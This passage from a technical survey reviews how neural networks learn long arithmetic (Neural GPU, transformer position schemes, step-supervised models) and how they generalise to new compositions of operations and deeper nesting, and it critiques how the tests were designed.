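Kaiser and Sutskever trained the network on about 10,000 random examples of each length up to 20 bits, moving to longer numbers as it learned shorter ones. The network has to use the same set of weights at every step, and a set that works is hard to find. They therefore started with six sets, which the network used in rotation, and gradually forced them to become equal. Without this technique, the network had trouble fitting even the training examples for multiplication.

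They compared it with an LSTM with attention and with a stack-RNN, a recurrent network whose memory is a trainable stack. The table gives exact-match scores.

| Test | Neural GPU | Stack-RNN | LSTM with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 20 bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Addition, 25 bits | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| Addition, 100 bits | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| Addition, 200 and 2,000 bits | 100% | 0% | 0% |
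| Multiplication, 20 bits | 100% | no result | 0% |
| Multiplication, 25, 200 and 2,000 bits | 100% | no result | 0% |

The Neural GPU figures are for the best network from a search over 729 combinations of training settings, each with its own random start. Many of the 729 worked at 40 or even 200 bits, but usually only a few worked at 2,000. The stack-RNN also had 729 attempts. Averaging the outputs of five Neural GPUs almost always gave perfect results on the binary tasks. In decimal, the network learned addition when its cells held 128 numbers instead of 24, but it never learned long multiplication.

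Price and colleagues later taught it decimal multiplication by training it in base 2, then base 4, then base 10. They also measured reliability across 13 tasks, with about 15 random starts for each. With 24 numbers per cell, 41 per cent of the networks got more than 99 per cent of the longer test problems right. With 128 numbers, 53 per cent did.

### Carries that random tests miss

In binary addition, the effect of a column on a carry depends on its two bits. Two ones create a carry, two zeros stop one, and a one with a zero passes it along. For random bits, the chances are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Once a carry exists, the probability that it runs through the next 20 columns is therefore

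(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576

or about one in a million.

Such a carry is rare even in long numbers. A random 2,000-bit sum has about 500 columns that create a carry, so about one sum in 2,100 contains a carry that runs 20 places. A network that failed on all of those sums would still score 99.95 per cent. The longest carry in a typical 2,000-bit sum runs only about nine places, because 500 × (1/2)⁹ is close to 1. So although the test inputs are a hundred times longer than 20-bit training examples, their longest carries are usually no longer than some the network could have seen in training.

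Price and colleagues tested long carries deliberately. Their addition networks got more than 99 per cent of much longer random sums right, but typically failed when a carry ran more than 20 places in binary. In decimal, a column passes a carry along only if its digits sum to nine, which happens one time in ten. So the chance that a carry runs seven places is one in ten million.

They trained a decimal-addition network from 1,121 random starts and measured how long a carry had to be before each network failed half the time. For 94 per cent of the networks, that length was between seven and nine digits. Almost all the rest reached at least 33 digits, about 1 per cent reached 52, and the best reached 112. They roughly extrapolated that it would take 200 million attempts to find a network that could carry across 1,000 digits.

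These limits seem to come from the training data. If the data resembled Kaiser and Sutskever's 200,000 examples, the longest carries in it would have run about 15 places in binary and five or six in decimal. Most networks therefore learned to carry only a little further than in any training example. Adding examples with long carries in 20-digit numbers raised the limit, so that a network could usually handle a carry of 20 places but not one of 30.

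### Small numbers and long expressions

The multiplication networks failed on other unusual inputs. One that was nearly perfect on random 100-digit decimal numbers could multiply 2 by 2, but gave a wrong answer when 99 zeros preceded each 2. Another got 38 of the 100 possible pairs of single digits wrong when each digit had zeros in front of it. Only one in ten billion random 100-digit strings starts with ten zeros, so a random test almost never includes such a case. Networks trained from different random starts failed on different pairs, so averaging several networks can correct those errors. Averaging did not help with long carries, because all the networks failed on them.

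Price and colleagues also trained the Neural GPU on binary expressions that mixed addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, where it had to follow the usual order of operations. After training on expressions of 41 symbols, it got 30 per cent of those with 201 symbols exactly right. One of their examples of that length contains 46 operations. If errors were independent, 30 per cent over 46 operations would mean about 97 per cent accuracy on each. That figure may overstate the network's ability, because many operations in a random expression are trivial, such as multiplying by zero.

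A network's score on random inputs estimates how often it will fail on similar inputs, which may be all a user needs to know. To support the claim that the network has learned addition, a test must also include inputs on which an almost correct procedure would fail. These are easy to construct for arithmetic because the rule is known.

Later work made the Neural GPU more reliable but still not exact. In *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*, Freivalds and Liepins (2017) replaced its smooth functions with piecewise-linear versions that reach their limits exactly, and added gates that copy data to neighbouring cells. On random 200-bit multiplication, all five of their trained networks got at least about 99 per cent of the output bits right. But at 99 per cent accuracy, a 4,000-bit output still has 40 wrong bits. When Freivalds and Liepins required every bit to be right,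 their best network failed on 19 of 1,024 inputs of length 4,001, and most of the networks made a few errors even on short inputs.

### How a transformer finds the right digits

Researchers have since trained many transformers to add, and these often fail before carrying matters, because they can't find the digits that belong in the same column. Attention by itself ignores order, so a transformer usually gets a vector for each symbol's position. With ordinary left-to-right numbering, the two units digits are four places apart in a three-digit sum and 101 places apart in a 100-digit sum. A network trained on numbers of up to 30 digits has never had to connect digits 101 places apart, and it has no trained vectors for the later positions.

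Adding one column is simple by comparison. There are only 200 cases, because each of the 100 pairs of digits can come with or without a carry. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, therefore regard finding the digits as the main difficulty. When their transformers trained on 10-digit sums failed at 11 digits, they often picked digits next to the right ones. The researchers used *index hints*, which put a matching letter before each digit, so that 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1. This works, but it doubles the length of the text.

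*Position coupling* provides the same information without extra symbols. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, gave digits of the same significance the same position number. For 653 + 49 = 702, they also padded the numbers with zeros and wrote the answer backwards:

| Symbol | 6 | 5 | 3 | + | 0 | 4 | 9 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
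| Coupled position | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The units digits 3, 9 and 2 all have position 8, and units digits share a position in the same way at any length. During training, the numbering starts from a random value (here 6), so that even short sums train the vectors that long sums will need. The designer still has to fix a largest position number in advance, which limits the length of the sums.

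McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) independently developed nearly the same idea, *Abacus embeddings*, in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*. These embeddings encode each digit's position from the start of its number, with the lowest digit first. They also tried a looped transformer, which applies the same layers repeatedly, and this raised accuracy beyond the training range from 92.9 to 99.1 per cent.

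| Method | Training | Test | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index hints, best of 10 runs (Zhou and colleagues) | up to 40 digits | 100 digits | over 98% |
| Position coupling, median run (Cho and colleagues) | up to 30 digits | 200 digits | over 95% |
| Abacus with looping, mean of 3 runs (McLeish and colleagues) | up to 20 digits | up to 100 digits | 99.1% |

All ten index-hint networks were perfect within the training range, but their accuracy on longer sums varied widely, so it matters whether a reported figure is the best, median or mean. The order of the training data made a large difference even when the starting weights were the same. Position coupling and Abacus gave much more consistent results.

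Cho and colleagues also proved that a one-layer transformer with coupled positions can represent addition for numbers of up to 2^⌊(d−17)/2⌋ − 2 digits, where d is the size of the vector for each symbol. With d = 57, that is about a million digits. A one-layer transformer without position information can't get more than 0.13 per cent of five-digit sums right, because it can't tell the order of the digits.

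### Reading the carry from the answer

If a transformer writes the answer backwards, starting with the units, it can work out each carry from the previous column alone. In 653 + 49, the tens digits sum to nine, so they pass on a carry only if they receive one from the units. By the time the transformer has to produce the hundreds digit, it has already written a 0 in the tens place. Since 5 + 4 gives 9 without a carry, the 0 shows that a carry arrived and must continue. In general, a carry leaves a column if its digits sum to ten or more, or if they sum to nine and the written digit is 0.

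A carry that began 50 columns earlier is therefore no harder than one that began in the previous column. The transformer needs only two digits and the last part of its answer, whereas the Neural GPU has to move the carry across its grid. Cho and colleagues found signs of this method in a trained one-layer network. One of its attention heads attended to the two digits to be added, and the other attended to the three digits that determine the carry.

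When a transformer writes the highest digit first, it has to work out the whole chain of carries before it writes anything. In 49,999 + 50,001, for example, the first digit of the answer depends on the last column. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) reconstructed the procedure of a small transformer that wrote its answers this way, and found that it handled simple carries but not cascades, where one carry causes another. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) found that almost all errors on 20-digit sums, which were beyond the training range, came from sums with at least three carries, including two in a row. The errors were mostly in the highest two digits. According to *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), language models tend to add correctly when looking one digit ahead is enough to determine the carry, and often fail when they would have to look further.

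Zhou and colleagues found about as many errors with a carry as without one, and concluded that carrying was not a major obstacle to longer sums. This is plausible because their best format writes the lowest digit first. But their count doesn't separate short chains of carries from long ones.

The main accuracy figures for position coupling and Abacus come from random numbers, so the calculation for the Neural GPU applies to them too. A random 200-digit decimal sum has about 90 columns that create a carry, and each carry has a one in ten chance of passing through the next column. The longest carry typically runs about two places. The scores are therefore strong evidence that these transformers find the right digits in long numbers, but almost no evidence that they can handle a carry of 50 places. The case that they can handle long carries depends on the argument about written digits and on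 the attention patterns, which Cho and colleagues examined in a network trained on sums of up to five digits.

### More numbers, and multiplication

Adding many numbers raises a new problem, because each digit of the answer depends on one digit from every number. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, had the transformer write out the running total after each number. For 57 + 48 + 96, it writes 0, 57, 105 and 201, each with the lowest digit first. They also gave every digit two position numbers, one for its column and one for the number it belongs to. Each new digit then depends on a small, fixed number of earlier digits, however many numbers are being added.

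The training problems had up to ten numbers of up to ten digits. The best configuration, a two-layer network, had a median accuracy of at least 90 per cent for every combination up to 30 numbers of 30 digits. The largest problems require 1,023 correct symbols in a row, so 90 per cent accuracy on them means about one error per 10,000 symbols. Without the running totals, accuracy beyond the training range was near zero.

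Multiplication is harder for transformers. McLeish and colleagues reached nearly perfect accuracy only within the training range of 15 digits. Cho and colleagues trained transformers on ten-digit numbers, using written intermediate products and a third set of position numbers. Those transformers multiplied 20-digit by 15-digit numbers with a median accuracy of at least 78.55 per cent.

### Training on single steps

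The longest error-free results of 2025 and 2026 come from networks with step supervision. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025), in *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, trained a network that moves over a grid like the head of a Turing machine. At each step it reads one symbol, writes one and moves by at most one cell. Its hidden state h changes by a matrix that depends on the symbol x:

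h ← A(x) h

Two more sets of weights turn h and x into the symbol to write and the direction to move. Papazov and colleagues wrote programs that do arithmetic on such a grid and trained the network to imitate them. The training data include what each program writes and where it moves, but not its internal state, so the network has to learn to remember a carry without being shown how.

| Task | Training examples | Longest training numbers | Longest numbers tested, with no errors |
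|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 20 | 3 digits | 3,850 digits |
| Decimal addition | 225 | 3 digits | 2,450 digits |
| Binary multiplication | 750 | 5 digits | 600 digits |
| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 5 digits | 180 digits |

The computer's memory limited the length of the numbers tested. At each length, the tests included ten random pairs and every pair of numbers made of one repeated digit, such as 777…7 + 444…4. Papazov and colleagues chose the repeated-digit pairs because the Neural GPU had struggled with repeated digits. For addition, however, these pairs don't test whether the network can pass one carry through many columns. In 777…7 + 444…4, every column creates its own carry, and in 555…5 + 444…4, every column would pass a carry along but none ever starts. A sum such as 999…9 + 1 would test this. The network would probably pass, since a carry puts it in much the same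 state whether the carry began one column ago or a thousand. It would fail only if small errors in h built up, and on decimal addition h stayed accurate enough for about 12 million steps.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) again uses a cellular automaton. The program first places the product of each pair of bits, a(i) × b(j), in row i and column j of a grid. It then repeats a single local rule that moves values diagonally towards the first column, where each cell keeps the remainder after division by two and passes the carry to the next row. A network with 321 weights learned this rule from single steps on numbers of two to six bits. The network rounds every cell to a whole number after each step, which removes small errors before they build up.

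The network multiplied 4,096-bit numbers without error, and all ten random starts succeeded. Five other designs, including transformers, also learned the single step perfectly but failed when they had to repeat it on larger grids. Wei concludes that long carries make multiplication hard only for networks that read the digits as one sequence. But the network had much less to learn than the Neural GPU, since Wei supplied both the layout and the correct result of every step.

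Wei tested 50 random pairs at this length, and the number of steps suggests that the carries were short. The values need about 4,095 steps to reach the first column, and the network finished after 4,106, so the carries continued for only about ten steps after the last values arrived. A better test would be to check every possible three-by-three block of cells. There are only a few thousand, because a cell outside the first column holds 0 or 1 and a cell in the first column never exceeds 3. A first-column cell receives at most a remainder of 1, a carry of 1 and an incoming value of 1. If the network handles every block correctly, rounding guarantees that it will multiply numbers of any length, including those with long carries.

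### Tests with difficult carries

Some recent tests deliberately include difficult carries. *Shattered Compositionality* tested small transformers on three-digit sums such as 999 + 999, in which every column carries. The transformers were generally accurate, but became less so as the sums included more numbers. In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), a large share of models' addition errors fitted one of two patterns. In the first, the model shifted one number by a few places. In the second, it carried from a column that summed to nine or failed to carry from one that summed to ten.

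A test that uses only sums with long carries can also mislead. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compared several kinds of sum on three versions of a language model. Accuracy was highest, between 96.8 and 100 per cent, when a carry ran through every digit. It was lowest, between 65.6 and 73.8 per cent, when the digits looked as if they would produce a long carry but did not. A model that tends to carry when it shouldn't would show this pattern. A fair test therefore needs pairs such as 49,999 + 50,001 and 49,999 + 50,000, which differ in a single digit, although the first carries through every digit and the second has no carry.

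## Do networks generalise to new combinations of known operations?

A network that adds long numbers repeats one operation many times. Tests of compositional generalisation instead require a network to combine operations in a way it did not see in training. In the most controlled experiments, networks trained only on final answers failed these tests completely, unless the new combination computed the same function as one they had already learned. Networks did much better in other experiments, but most of those tested a different kind of novelty.

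### SCAN

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 short commands that a network must translate into actions. "Jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP, and "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. Words such as "twice" and "and" act as operations because they work on whatever the rest of the command produces. Lake and Baroni trained many recurrent networks and varied which commands they held out for testing.

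| Absent from training | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of the commands | 99.8% |
| All commands that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| All longer commands containing "turn left" | 90.3% |
| All longer commands containing "jump" | 1.2% |

In the last two tests, the training data included "turn left" or "jump" as a command on its own, and the other verbs in every kind of combination. The two results differ so much because the action LTURN also occurs in the translations of commands such as "walk left". The networks could therefore learn how LTURN fits into longer sequences, whereas JUMP appeared only by itself.

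Accuracy rose to 38.3 per cent when eight longer commands with "jump" were added to the training data, to 77.8 per cent with 16 and to 88.4 per cent with 32. A system that had learned the rule "X twice means X X" would not need any of these examples. Even the success with "turn left" did not look like rule-following, because one network correctly translated "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left".

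The "jump" test may be unfair, because nothing in the training data shows that jumping is the same kind of action as walking. Lake and Baroni acknowledged this, and *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. A later version, described in *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?* (2021), comes closer to testing new combinations of operations. It withholds every command that contains both "around" and "right" from training, although each word appears there in other commands.

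Other designs soon did better. The convolutional networks in *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs* (2019) were nearly perfect on "turn left", and later methods solved the "jump" test as well. Lake and Baroni had warned that a special copying mechanism might solve SCAN without helping on other problems, so a high score on SCAN is weak evidence of general compositional ability.

### Unseen pairs of string operations

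Hupkes and colleagues trained networks to apply ten string operations, such as `reverse`, `append` and `repeat`. For example, `repeat A B C` gives A B C A B C. The operations can be nested. The training data left out four pairs of neighbouring operations but included each operation in many other pairs. A transformer got 92 per cent of ordinary test expressions right, but only 72 per cent of expressions containing an unseen pair. An LSTM fell from 79 to 53 per cent and a convolutional network from 85 to 56 per cent.

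They suggested that the networks learn frequent pairs as single chunks. A network that treats `repeat copy` as one operation does well when every pair occurs in training, but it has no separately learned operations to combine when a pair is missing. In another test that supports this, they made the transformer evaluate each expression one operation at a time, feeding each result back in as input. The final output matched the one it gave for the whole expression in only 54 per cent of cases.

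Some of the four unseen pairs were more like the training expressions than others. The operation `remove_second` takes two strings and returns the first, so `repeat remove_second X , Y` gives the same result as `repeat X`, a kind of expression the networks had been trained on. The transformer scored 80 per cent on both pairs that included `remove_second`, but 53 and 73 per cent on the other two. This is only weak evidence that the similarity helped, because `remove_second` is an easy operation and the convolutional network's scores did not follow the same pattern.

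### Different sequences, same function

Pruthi and colleagues focused their 2026 study on this problem. They call two sequences of operations *composition equivalent* if both give the same outputs for the same inputs. Three of their operations illustrate the effect. "Sort" puts letters in alphabetical order, "filter" keeps only the vowels, and "mode" returns the most frequent letter, or the alphabetically first if there is a tie.

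| Order of operations | papaya | carrot |
|---|---|---|
| Sort, filter, mode | a | a |
| Filter, sort, mode | a | a |
| Filter, mode, sort | a | a |
| Sort, mode, filter | a | nothing |
| Mode, sort, filter | a | nothing |
| Mode, filter, sort | a | nothing |

The six orders compute only two functions. Sorting doesn't change which letters a string contains, so the result depends only on whether the filter comes before the mode. If the training data include the first and fourth orders, the network has already computed both functions. It can get the other four orders right by learning to ignore the word "sort", without being able to carry out the three operations in sequence.

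Equivalence can also be partial, as "banana" and "pepper" showed earlier. The two functions agree whenever the most frequent letter is a vowel.

### What happens without equivalents

Pruthi and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on sequences of two to six operations, each used at most once. The networks received the names of the operations and a six-letter string. Direct models output only the final string, while *step-by-step models* also output the string after each operation. The networks trained on four fifths of the possible orders, and the rest were kept for testing. On the orders used in training, the networks got 90 to 100 per cent of new strings right.

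The researchers used two sets of six operations. The mixed set contained sort, filter, mode, shift (which replaces each letter with the next one in the alphabet), concatenate (which joins two strings) and union (which joins two strings but drops repeated letters). The control set contained random one-to-one mappings, each with its own fixed table for replacing letters. Applying random mappings in a different order almost never produces the same function, and a check on 1,000 strings found no duplicates.

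On the random mappings, direct models scored zero on unseen orders at every length from two to six. A network that got each letter right half the time would get about 1.6 per cent of six-letter strings entirely correct, so a score of zero suggests that the models had little partial success either. A shortage of layers is unlikely to explain the failure, since networks with 12 layers behaved similarly to those with three.

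The training task may explain the failure. Applying two mappings in a row is equivalent to applying a single mapping of 26 letters. Training included 24 of the 30 possible ordered pairs of different operations, so a network could fit all the training data by memorising 24 × 26 = 624 letter replacements. Training on final answers does little to make it store the six original mappings separately.

Adding a seventh operation that does nothing raised the accuracy of direct models from zero to nearly perfect. Six mappings and one "do nothing" can be arranged in 5,040 orders, but these compute only 720 functions, because "do nothing" can stand in any of the seven places without affecting the result. Each test order therefore has six equivalents, and in a random split the chance that none of them is in training is 0.2⁶, or about 6 in 100,000. The network only has to learn to ignore one symbol. Researchers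 often add such a symbol just to make all sequences the same length, which can make a model that fails completely on new combinations appear to generalise.

In the mixed set, Pruthi and colleagues controlled the number of equivalents. They ran every sequence of six operations on 1,000 random inputs and linked any two whose outputs agreed at least 1 per cent of the time. Linked sequences formed a group. They then varied how many test sequences had a member of their group in the training data.

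| Test sequences with an equivalent in training | Accuracy of direct models |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 22.0% |
| 70% | 44.9% |
| 100% | 78.2% |

Having an equivalent in training was necessary but often not enough. Accuracy in the 50 per cent row was 10 per cent, but it would have been about 39 per cent if the network had answered half the test sequences as well as in the last row. In the experiments with random mappings, a network needed four or five equivalents of a sequence in training before it could handle the other equivalents. When Gemma 3-1B, a language model with a billion weights, was fine-tuned, its accuracy rose similarly with the number of shared equivalents.

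A threshold above 1 per cent leaves partial equivalents in the training data. In a separate set of runs, accuracy on a split with no shared groups was 4 per cent with a 1 per cent threshold and 84 per cent with a 95 per cent threshold. The 95 per cent threshold removes only near-exact duplicates, and a researcher who used it would have concluded that the network could compose.

In the mixed set, grouping sequences by their outputs also tends to group those with the same ending. One group consisted of 24 sequences that all ended with union and concatenate. Since the other four operations can be ordered in 24 ways, withholding this group removed every sequence with that ending from training. Part of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from an unfamiliar arrangement of operations. The random mappings avoid this problem because their training orders were chosen at random, so the zero score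 there is stronger evidence.

### Module coverage

Pruthi and colleagues use the term *module coverage* for the extent to which operations appear in training in the same positions, and next to the same neighbours, as in the test. Suppose a network is trained on the four orders of sort, filter and mode that don't begin with mode, and tested on the two that do. Every neighbouring pair in the test, such as mode followed by sort, also occurs in training, but the network has never had to apply mode to the original string.

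Most gaps in coverage are a matter of degree. The researchers measured them with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions departs from another:

D = (1/k) Σⱼ Σₜ P_test(j, t) · log [P_test(j, t) / P_train(j, t)]

Here P(j, t) is the share of sequences that have operation t in position j, and k is the number of positions. D is zero when the training and test shares match. If mode comes first in 10 per cent of training sequences but 50 per cent of test sequences, and sort and filter split the rest equally in both sets, the first position contributes 0.51 to the sum. As D increased, accuracy fell steadily for both direct and step-by-step models.

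Gaps in the training data probably explain the main failure of the step-by-step models. They were nearly perfect on unseen orders with the same number of operations as in training, even for the random mappings, but did worse the more that number differed. To test a network on two operations after training it on six, the researchers filled the remaining five places with "do nothing". In training, "do nothing" had filled only one place in seven and never appeared twice in a row. The unfamiliar filler may therefore explain the poor results as much as the number of operations does.

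Equivalences also sometimes let the step-by-step models give a correct final string after incorrect intermediate ones in the mixed set. With random mappings, which have no such equivalences, the final string was right only when all the intermediate strings were.

### Predicting what a program outputs

Pruthi and colleagues tested whether equivalence matters outside artificial tasks by fine-tuning the language model Llama3-8B to predict the output of short programs. The programs came from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that includes several people's solutions to the same programming problem. Two solutions may use different steps but compute the same function.

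The researchers picked nine problems with six solutions each. They put four of the six solutions into the fine-tuning data for none, five or all nine problems, keeping the total amount of data constant. Accuracy on the remaining solutions rose substantially as more problems had solutions in the fine-tuning data. When none did, fine-tuning barely helped. The pattern held when the researchers replaced the function names with random strings, so the model was not just linking names to answers.

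A few functions improved even without an equivalent in the data, and the researchers don't claim that equivalence accounts for the whole effect. Solutions to the same problem can also share lines of code, and the researchers could not control length, order or coverage in real programs. Their controlled experiments cover only operations applied in a straight sequence, so it remains open whether the same two factors matter as much for nested or branching procedures.

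### New inputs to a familiar combination

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, found that direct models could generalise perfectly on a task that also composes two random tables:

t = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃)

The network receives three symbols and has to output t without being given the intermediate result of f₁. In the test, each look-up in the two tables had contributed to some training example, but the combination was new.

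They explain the success by substitution. If the pairs (a, b) and (c, d) have always led to the same output when followed by the same third symbol, the network can treat the pairs as interchangeable. If it was trained on the answer for (a, b, e), it can give the same answer for (c, d, e). They define the *coverage* of a training set as every input that such substitutions can connect to a training example. Accuracy stayed at chance for inputs outside the coverage.

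One shared context is rarely enough evidence for a substitution. With 50 symbols, 5,000 training examples put every test input within reach on the weakest evidence, but the network needed about 20,000 to answer them all. Chang and colleagues proved that a learner of this kind needs roughly n^c examples for n symbols, with

c = 2.5 − 0.5/k

where k is the number of shared contexts it requires. The exponent they measured was 2.26, so doubling the number of symbols multiplies the data needed by almost five. It stayed the same for networks of 68 million to 1.5 billion weights. A larger network therefore did not make substitution need any less data.

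Substitution works badly when a procedure uses the same input twice. In another task, x₂ went into f₁ and also directly into f₂. Two pairs were interchangeable only if they had the same second symbol, so there was much less evidence for each substitution. The network did not fully generalise in normal training, even when it had seen most of the combinations. After 36,000 passes through the data it reached 96 per cent, but its internal activity still showed a separate version of each intermediate result for every value of x₂.

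These findings are compatible with the zero score on Pruthi and colleagues' random mappings, because in Chang and colleagues' task the network always applies f₁ and then f₂, and only the inputs vary. Learning which inputs are interchangeable does not enable the network to apply the tables in a new order.

### More tasks and larger networks

The best case for scale comes from Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. They defined each task by combining a few modules from a larger set, where a module is a matrix of weights Θ. The correct output for an input x is

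y = Ω · ReLU(Σ zₘ Θₘ x)

Each number zₘ is the strength of one chosen module, ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and Ω is the same for all tasks. An ordinary feedforward network received x and a description of the modules and had to produce y.

When each task combined up to three of 16 modules, the network's predictions for unseen combinations had an R² of 0.95 to 1.00, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. It achieved this with six kinds of task description, including sentences and worked examples. Performance improved with more training tasks and, given enough data, with larger networks. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks.

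The choice of training tasks also mattered. Every module had to appear in training, and the tasks could not split the modules into groups that were never combined with each other. Scores were also lower when some modules appeared rarely. Redhardt and colleagues proved that a network can represent all the tasks with a number of neurons proportional to the number of modules, but it is not known when gradient descent will find that solution.

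Composition equivalence can't explain this success, because their definition requires different combinations to compute different functions. More importantly, the modules are added together and none works on another's result, so the experiment tests new mixtures of operations more than composition in the sense used here.

New combinations are much easier to predict when the components' values simply add. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, analysed kernel models, which approximate networks whose internal representations stay fixed while only the output weights learn. For an unseen combination of two components, these models can only add a value for one to a value for the other. Suppose A with X gives 4, A with Y gives 6, and B with X gives 5. The model predicts 5 + 6 − 4 = 7 for B with Y, which is right if the task is a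 sum.

Now suppose there are two classes, and the task is to output 1 if two items belong to the same class and 0 otherwise. A matches X, A doesn't match Y, and B doesn't match X, so B must match Y and the answer for B and Y should be 1. The model predicts 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. Lippl and Stachenfeld found that several deep image networks behaved as the theory predicts on tasks that adding can solve. Redhardt and colleagues' task is much closer to a sum than a sequence of random tables is, although the ReLU keeps it from being purely a sum.

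Experiments on images also suggest that the variety of training data matters more than the amount. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), accuracy dropped by 27 to 95 per cent on unseen combinations of visual properties. More images of the same combinations did not solve the problem, but a wider range of values for each property helped. In theory, two combinations per value are enough for perfect generalisation if the network represents each combination as the sum of the representations of its properties.

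### Learning from many small problems

In *meta-learning*, a network trains on thousands of small problems, each with its own rules, so that it learns to infer new rules from examples. Lake and Baroni suggested this approach in their SCAN paper, and in 2023 they developed it into a method that they also tested on SCAN. *Compositional-ARC* (2025) describes that method and extends it to spatial puzzles.

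In *Circuit explained*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) worked out how a small transformer trained in this way solves such problems. Each problem defines some symbols and functions. For instance, A means red, B means blue and D means pink, and "B S D" gives pink, blue, pink. The network has to infer that S outputs its second argument, then its first, then its second again, so the answer to "A S B" is blue, red, blue. After training on 10,000 problems, the network got 94 per cent of 2,000 new ones right.

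Tang and colleagues traced this to a chain of attention heads that carries out three steps:

1. Replace each colour in the example output with the position of the argument it came from, giving second, first, second.
2. Attach the new arguments, A and B, to those positions.
3. Output the colours of the new arguments in that order.

This is a learned form of the variable binding that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought such networks lacked. The evidence is stronger than attention maps alone because the researchers disabled individual heads and edited the network's internal activity, and the output changed as they predicted.

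Whether this counts as generalising to something new depends on what the new problem is compared with. Russin and colleagues explain that it is outside the distribution of the examples in the network's prompt, but is the same kind of problem as the thousands in training. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) objects that Lake and Baroni's model still makes unsystematic errors, which a system that had grasped the rules would not make. The problems in Tang and colleagues' experiment apply only one function at a time, so they test whether the network can apply a function to new arguments, not whether it can chain functions.

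### How much data a combination needs

A network that can't handle a new combination immediately might still learn it from a few examples if it already knows the parts. Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms* by training transformers with the LLaMA architecture from scratch. In one task, the last two letters of each word point to the next word in a chain, and the network has to output the right-hand neighbour of every word it visits. The training data also included simpler tasks that taught each part, such as following the chain or copying a list.

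The network learned all the simpler tasks but needed about a million examples to learn the full one, roughly ten times as many as all the simpler tasks required together. Leaving the simpler tasks out of training made little difference, which suggests that the network did not reuse what it had learned from them. Three other tasks, including multiplication, gave the same overall result.

By contrast, a simple search program that had the basic operations as ready-made code learned the full task from a single example. The program had an advantage because its operations were already separate and exact, but its result shows how little information is needed to learn the combination itself. Supervising intermediate results in a network's middle layers also helped. A network of 28 million weights trained this way learned the task from 300,000 examples, whereas an ordinary network of 150 million weights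 learned nothing useful from that many.

### What counts as new

Much of the disagreement comes from the different things these experiments changed.

| Experiment | New in the test | Familiar from training |
|---|---|---|
| Lake and Baroni, "jump" | One verb in every longer command | The other words and how they combine |
| Pruthi and colleagues, random mappings | The function that the whole sequence computes | Each mapping |
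| Chang and colleagues | The combination of inputs | The sequence of operations |
| Redhardt and colleagues | The mixture of modules | Each module and the rule for adding them |
| Tang and colleagues | The definitions in the prompt | The kind of problem |

Even a careful measure of novelty can count a combination as new when the function it computes is not. One common method, described in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026), looks for tests that combine familiar parts in unfamiliar ways by comparing how often each part, and each combination, occurs in training and in the test. By this measure, "filter, sort, mode" is new to a network that has seen only "sort, filter, mode", though the two compute the same function. Some of the unseen templates in Neural Programmer's test were new only in this way. Pruthi and colleagues argue that a combination should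 count as new only if it computes a function that no training sequence computes. That is the right standard for deciding whether a network can compose, although someone who only needs correct answers may not care how the network finds them.

The disagreement about scale is harder to settle by defining terms. *COGITAO* (2025) tested Redhardt and colleagues' conclusion on visual puzzles that combine several transformations of a grid. Increasing the networks from 1 million to 25 million weights did not noticeably improve their performance on unseen combinations. But every network was trained on 100,000 examples, and Redhardt and colleagues had found that larger networks help only when there is enough training data. A fairer test would increase both the variety of combinations and the size of the network, using operations that work on each other's results.

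## Can a network handle deeper nesting than it was trained on?

Deeper nesting requires more operations in sequence. Networks that apply the same layers repeatedly can take as many steps as a problem needs, and several have solved problems nested more deeply than any they were trained on. The most accurate results come from a 2026 design that has much of the evaluation procedure built in.

### How a stack of layers runs out

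In ((2 + 3) × 4) + 1, the multiplication can't start until the first addition has finished, so a transformer's parallel processing doesn't help. If each operation takes one layer, a network with six layers can evaluate six levels of nesting. A layer could perform two operations at once, but only by learning each pair as if it were a new operation.

In *The Neural Data Router*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) measured this limit with chains of look-up tables. Each problem gave one of eight symbols and a list of tables to apply to it in turn, and the network had to output the final symbol. Training chains had up to five tables, and test chains had nine or ten. The ranges below cover two ways of writing a chain, with the starting symbol first or last.

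| Layers | Chains like those in training | Chains of 9–10 functions |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | 100% | 99–100% |
| 10 | 100% | 62–75% |
| 8 | 100% | 23–24% |
| 4 | 68–96% | 13–14% |

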